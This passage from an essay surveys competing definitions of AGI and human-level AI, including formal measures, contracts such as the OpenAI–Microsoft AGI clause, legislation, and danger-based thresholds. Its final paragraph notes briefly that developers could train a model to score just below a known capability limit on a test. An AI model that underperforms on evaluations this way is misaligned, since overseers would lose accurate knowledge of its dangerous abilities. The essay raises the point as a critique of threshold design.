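Majumdar turns the lack of a cut-off into a theorem. A system can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and fail for another mix that is almost identical. For example, a standard might require an average score of 90%, and a machine might get 90.5%. If the examiners replace a random 1% of the tasks with ones the machine always fails, its score becomes:

0.99 × 90.5% ≈ 89.6%

The machine no longer qualifies, although it has not changed. But every pass mark has this problem. Universities still use exams to award degrees, even though a student who barely passes might have failed if the examiner had swapped one question.

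A strict standard is also possible for something with many dimensions. The decathlon combines ten events, and there is no natural exchange rate between centimetres in the high jump and seconds in the 1,500 metres. Athletes nevertheless accept the points table that World Athletics publishes, because they have a governing body and all want the table for the same purpose, to decide the winner. People who use the term "human-level AI" have no such body and want a standard for several different purposes.

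### Different users, different purposes

People need different standards of human-level AI for different purposes. An economist estimating when machines will cause job losses needs to know what they can do and at what price, but not whether they are conscious. Someone assessing danger needs to know whether a machine could break into a power station's computers, but not whether it can do laundry. A philosopher trying to understand minds may care most about how the machine gets its answers. Medicine similarly has separate standards for fitness to fly an airliner, return to work and have an operation, and the lack of a single standard isn't usually considered a flaw.

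Using one term for all these purposes hides the disagreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus". They add that deciding which abilities count is partly a political and ethical choice, because it depends on what people want machines for. Aguilera Briones borrows an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that people will always argue about words like "art" and "democracy" because these words praise things as well as describe them. The word "intelligence" also does both. If AGI is this kind of concept, better evidence about machines won't end the argument.

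Differences of purpose explain why an economist and a philosopher define human-level AI differently, but forecasters also use different definitions, even though they all want to date the arrival of very capable AI. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, Grace and her colleagues about every task, and the Forecasting Research Institute about 90% of non-physical tasks. Their definitions probably differ because each group fixed faults it saw in the earlier wording, and nobody had the authority to impose a single definition.

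### Moved goalposts and poor tests

Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, including programs that won at chess and Go and the rise of chatbots. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* repeats a complaint from *A Definition of AGI* that the term "AGI" is a "constantly moving goalpost". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that people twenty years earlier would have accepted that systems like GPT-4 had general intelligence comparable to a human's, and that critics now wanted to change the test.

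Writing from twenty years earlier doesn't really support Hinton. Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005, and GPT-4 could not do most of the jobs on his list. Machines still haven't passed the test, so nobody has had to make it harder.

Critics move the goalposts when they reject a test after a machine passes it, without a reason that would have been just as good beforehand. But if a machine can pass without having the ability the test was supposed to reveal, the test is a poor measure, and dropping it is a reasonable response to experience.

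Chess was a poor measure of general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the reasonable prediction that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without having general intelligence, and it couldn't hold a conversation. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had good reason to.

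The Turing test is a similar case. Searle published his objections in 1980 and Block in 1981, and in 1991 Harnad proposed requiring the machine to be a robot. All three wrote more than thirty years before GPT-4.5 passed, so they weren't changing the standard in response to its success.

Some critics may still have moved the goalposts. One reader of Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models. Anyone who argued that way and now dismisses AI's proofs as mere calculation should explain why proofs seemed important before. But different critics can hold different standards. If one professor said in 1990 that chess would prove intelligence and another says in 2026 that housework would, neither has changed their mind. To show that someone moved the goalposts, we need to know that person's standard before and after, which is a good reason to write bets down, as Marcus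 and Brundage did.

Some definitions of AGI have become easier to meet. Altman, for example, has described it in less demanding terms than OpenAI's Charter does. Musser thinks the leading companies are now trying to remove the distinction between people and machines that people in the field used to defend.

### What companies gain

A company can raise money on the promise of AGI more easily if nobody can say exactly what it has promised. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term while the company continues to raise money to build it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that commercial incentives also favour definitions based on economic value, whether or not economic value is a good goal for research.

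But the vagueness is older than these companies. McCarthy defended it on principle, and Simon had no product to sell when he wrote of "any work that a man can do". Early AGI researchers used the term to rally people around a shared ambition, which didn't require an exact definition. Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told Fortune (2024) that the "G" was a signal to people who still wanted "to do the big thing".

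Companies don't all benefit from the same definition of AGI. A company that has promised AGI to investors gains by announcing it early, but one that would face new regulation on reaching it has reason to deny it. Google DeepMind published one of the more detailed scales and placed its own chatbot at the lowest level above "No AI". Commercial interest therefore better explains why a particular company favors a certain definition than why the term is vague.

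### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

For several years, a contract gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in how AGI was defined. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so OpenAI had a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. According to Aguilera Briones, public reports indicate that OpenAI had the right to make the initial decision about whether AGI existed.

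The Charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute over that much money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the wordings that followed. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

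A sum of money is precise, but it doesn't measure what a machine can do. A chatbot that made a profit of $20 a year on each of 500 million subscribers would earn $10 billion a year and reach $100 billion in ten years without getting any better. A machine that could do everything people do might earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones. The word "ability" also means that someone has to predict future profits. The threshold makes more sense as a financial term, because it ensures that investors get their return before Microsoft's rights end.

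In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This dealt with the conflict of interest but not the ambiguity, because the experts would still need a definition and the announcement didn't give one. The companies also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so those rights would end even if the experts never agreed.

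The same deal made the definition less important to Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the deal freed the company to pursue superintelligence on its own (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*).

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they revised the contract again, and the announcement of the new terms doesn't mention AGI (Microsoft, 2026). Under those terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive.

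Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies didn't explain the change or say whether the panel still has a role. Under the published terms, though, reaching AGI no longer affects the payments or the licence.

The clause was never applied, because OpenAI never formally declared AGI and so the panel had nothing to judge. The two companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, yet they tried a profit threshold, then a panel, and ended up with calendar dates and a cap. They may have had other reasons to drop the clause, but this suggests that a usable definition was very hard to write.

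### Laws that mention AGI

In July 2025 U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *Senate Bill 2604*, which would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes this definition very broad, since a system far behind people today might have the potential to catch up.

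In December, the U.S. Congress ordered a very similar committee in its annual defence law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Congress renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and dropped the definition of AGI. The text defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, which it still mentions four times.

The omission does little harm, because the section applies whether or not AGI has arrived. The committee has to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, and it can do that without deciding what to call them. Its report is due by January 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee had been set up, although the deadline for doing so was April 1.

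A definition would matter much more in a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this definition already covers models that are better than most adults at mathematics, programming and translation. The company could reply by listing what the models still get wrong. The court would then have to decide what counts as matching human performance, which researchers have failed to settle in decades.

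The proposal also uses "superintelligence" for something close to what most people call AGI. President Trump has relabelled AI itself as "Super intelligence", according to Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Lawmakers who needed a strict threshold that companies could apply have mostly used the amount of computation in training, rather than a comparison between machines and people. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as they learn to achieve more with the same amount of computation.

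### A vague destination on a long drive

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the term to the destination of a long drive. If the destination is vague, people only start arguing about it when they arrive. A family driving from London to "the Scottish Highlands" would all agree to go north for the first 400 miles. Near Perth, one of them might say they had arrived and another might disagree. By Inverness they would all agree that they had arrived.

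The comparison fits much of the history. Researchers who wanted human-level AI in 1995 had good reasons to work on learning, vision and language, whichever definition they preferred. The loudest argument about the term "AGI" came in September 2026, when OpenAI's president suggested that the AGI era had begun.

But some people need an exact definition well before human-level AI arrives. OpenAI and Microsoft needed one in 2019 to divide up future rights, when AGI seemed far away. Forecasters need one too. In surveys of AI researchers, forecasts for when machines could do "every task" and "every occupation" were about 70 to 100 years apart, even when both seemed distant.

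Some critics think the trouble goes deeper and that the concept never made sense. Majumdar writes a claim about AGI in this form:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the rule for scoring performance, and B is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. If any of these is missing, Majumdar considers the claim undefined rather than false.

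That seems right, but it doesn't make the concept incoherent. "It is three o'clock" is neither true nor false until someone names a place, and people dealt with that by agreeing on time zones. Majumdar's formula lists what an agreement about AGI would have to cover.

Majumdar also proves that no computer program could examine every possible system and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. The proof relies on a general result in computer science that no program can reliably predict from other programs' code what they will do in every case. For the same reason, no program can always determine whether another program will ever crash, yet companies still learn a lot from testing software. Tests may likewise provide good evidence about whether a system is AGI, even though they can't be right in every case.

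If AGI is a contested concept like art, as Aguilera Briones suggests, the argument over its definition may never end. In Irving's comparison to a drive across a border, the argument ends a little way past the border. Irving is probably closer to right about definitions based on performance, because a machine that did every mental and physical job better and more cheaply than anyone would meet all of them, including those of people who disagree about today's models. The dispute over these definitions would last from when machines met the easiest one until they met the hardest. People who require human-like thought or consciousness could go on disagreeing after that.

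Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that AGI is a bad goal for research even if someone can define it. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. If the field needs a single goal as well, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a worthy aim but much vaguer than AGI.

### Universal intelligence

Some researchers would drop the comparison with people altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed to measure how well an agent achieves goals in every environment that a computer could simulate:

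Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game, and E is the set of all computable ones.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones.
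- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

To see how the weights work, take just two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complicated one scores:

0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.113

An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complicated one scores only:

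0.5/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.063

Legg and Hutter's formula contains no human level because it doesn't refer to people. A person gets a score like any other agent, and no score on the scale is special. Legg and Hutter intended this because they thought human intelligence was too limited to be the standard.

Nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program that simulates one. The length of that program also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can push an agent's score close to the lowest or highest possible value. Because nobody knows the human score, the formula can't show whether a machine has passed it.

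The weights also poorly match what forecasters care about. An environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and simulating a hospital ward would surely take far more bits than that, so a machine could be very bad at nursing with no noticeable effect on its score.

### Adaptable specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Yann LeCun and three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argue that people are a bad yardstick for generality because human intelligence is itself specialised. They say that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and that people think their intelligence is general because they can't see which abilities they lack. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, who is good at chess compared with other people but would lose to a program that isn't especially hard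 to write.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of these. Both sides have a point, since a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's search with a pencil, but at one position a minute, one second of it would take about 380 years.

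They propose to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialized systems, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, to reach this level first, because a system that devotes limited resources to a few tasks should do better at them than one that divides the same resources among many.

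Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real problems have a lot in common, so skill at one often helps with another. General language models have also recently overtaken every system designed for robots in Playground's index, which counts against the prediction about specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often specialise internally by sending different inputs to different parts. That is true of many models, but counting it as specialisation makes their claim much harder to refute.

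SAI has several problems as a replacement for "human-level". The definition still compares machines with people, so someone has to decide which people. It also covers useful tasks that humans can't do, but the paper doesn't define "utility" and leaves that debate to others. The definition sets no threshold for learning speed, so it is unclear whether a machine that takes a month to learn plumbing is an SAI. The paper criticises OpenAI's Charter because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing "any task humans can do" would require one too.

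Learning speed is still worth measuring, as Chollet had already argued.

### Transformative AI

Another proposal defines AI by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy described *transformative AI* as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It doesn't have to match people at any particular task, and a collection of narrow programs could qualify. For someone who mainly wants to know when the world will change, this definition is much more useful than a test of whether a machine can do a specific human job, such as cutting hair.

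"As large as the industrial revolution" is vague too, but economists can put numbers on it. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy in a 2020 forecast. At 3% growth a year the economy doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in less than three:

ln 2 / ln 1.03 ≈ 23.4 years, and ln 2 / ln 1.30 ≈ 2.6 years

If we define transformative AI by its effects, people may recognise it only afterwards. English writers did not commonly use the phrase "industrial revolution" until the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began. The effects also depend on more than the technology. If governments banned a very capable system, or a war kept companies from using it, it would not count as transformative. Cotra avoided this problem by asking what would happen if people used the AI wherever it was profitable. But her version again defines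 transformative AI by ability, and someone has to estimate effects that nobody has seen.

The delay would be much worse for a law. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because regulation has to work before the harm happens. It recommends exact limits on earlier steps, and cites nuclear treaties as a case where this approach succeeded.

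### Danger below or beside human level

If the main worry is danger, "human-level" may be the wrong threshold. A machine's weaknesses are reassuring only if it needs the missing skills to do harm, and an AI that can't tie a knot or recognise sarcasm could still break into computers.

Machines can also make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly surrounding a group of its stones, a threat that a moderately good human player would notice. The program could still beat every professional in normal play. Someone who examined it beforehand might have concluded that it lacked a basic skill and so couldn't be superhuman.

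Some dangers come from speed and volume rather than unusual ability. A person who writes convincing letters can cheat a few victims a day, but a program that writes no better could send a different letter to every adult in the country in an afternoon.

AI could also speed up research long before it could replace researchers. A formula from computing called Amdahl's law shows by how much:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

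Here p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster it does that share. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, the results are:

| Share of research done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

An AI that did 80% of research would make it almost five times as fast, although it would still fail any definition that included the other 20%. But the table also shows that going from 95% to 100% has a much larger effect than going from 0% to 80%, because the remaining human work is slow and delays everything else. So it matters whether a machine can do everything in research, even if it can't do everything outside research.

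The old "human-level" threshold is still useful because it is easy to explain to a minister or a voter and gives a rough deadline for preparing. A machine that can do everything people can do can also do the harmful things people do, so it is sensible to be ready by the time human-level AI arrives. However, AI could be dangerous before then.

Separate thresholds for hacking, weapons design or automated research would give earlier warnings. But someone would have to work out in advance which abilities are dangerous, and a threat that nobody listed would trigger no warning. Developers who know exactly where a limit is can also train a model to score just below it on the test.
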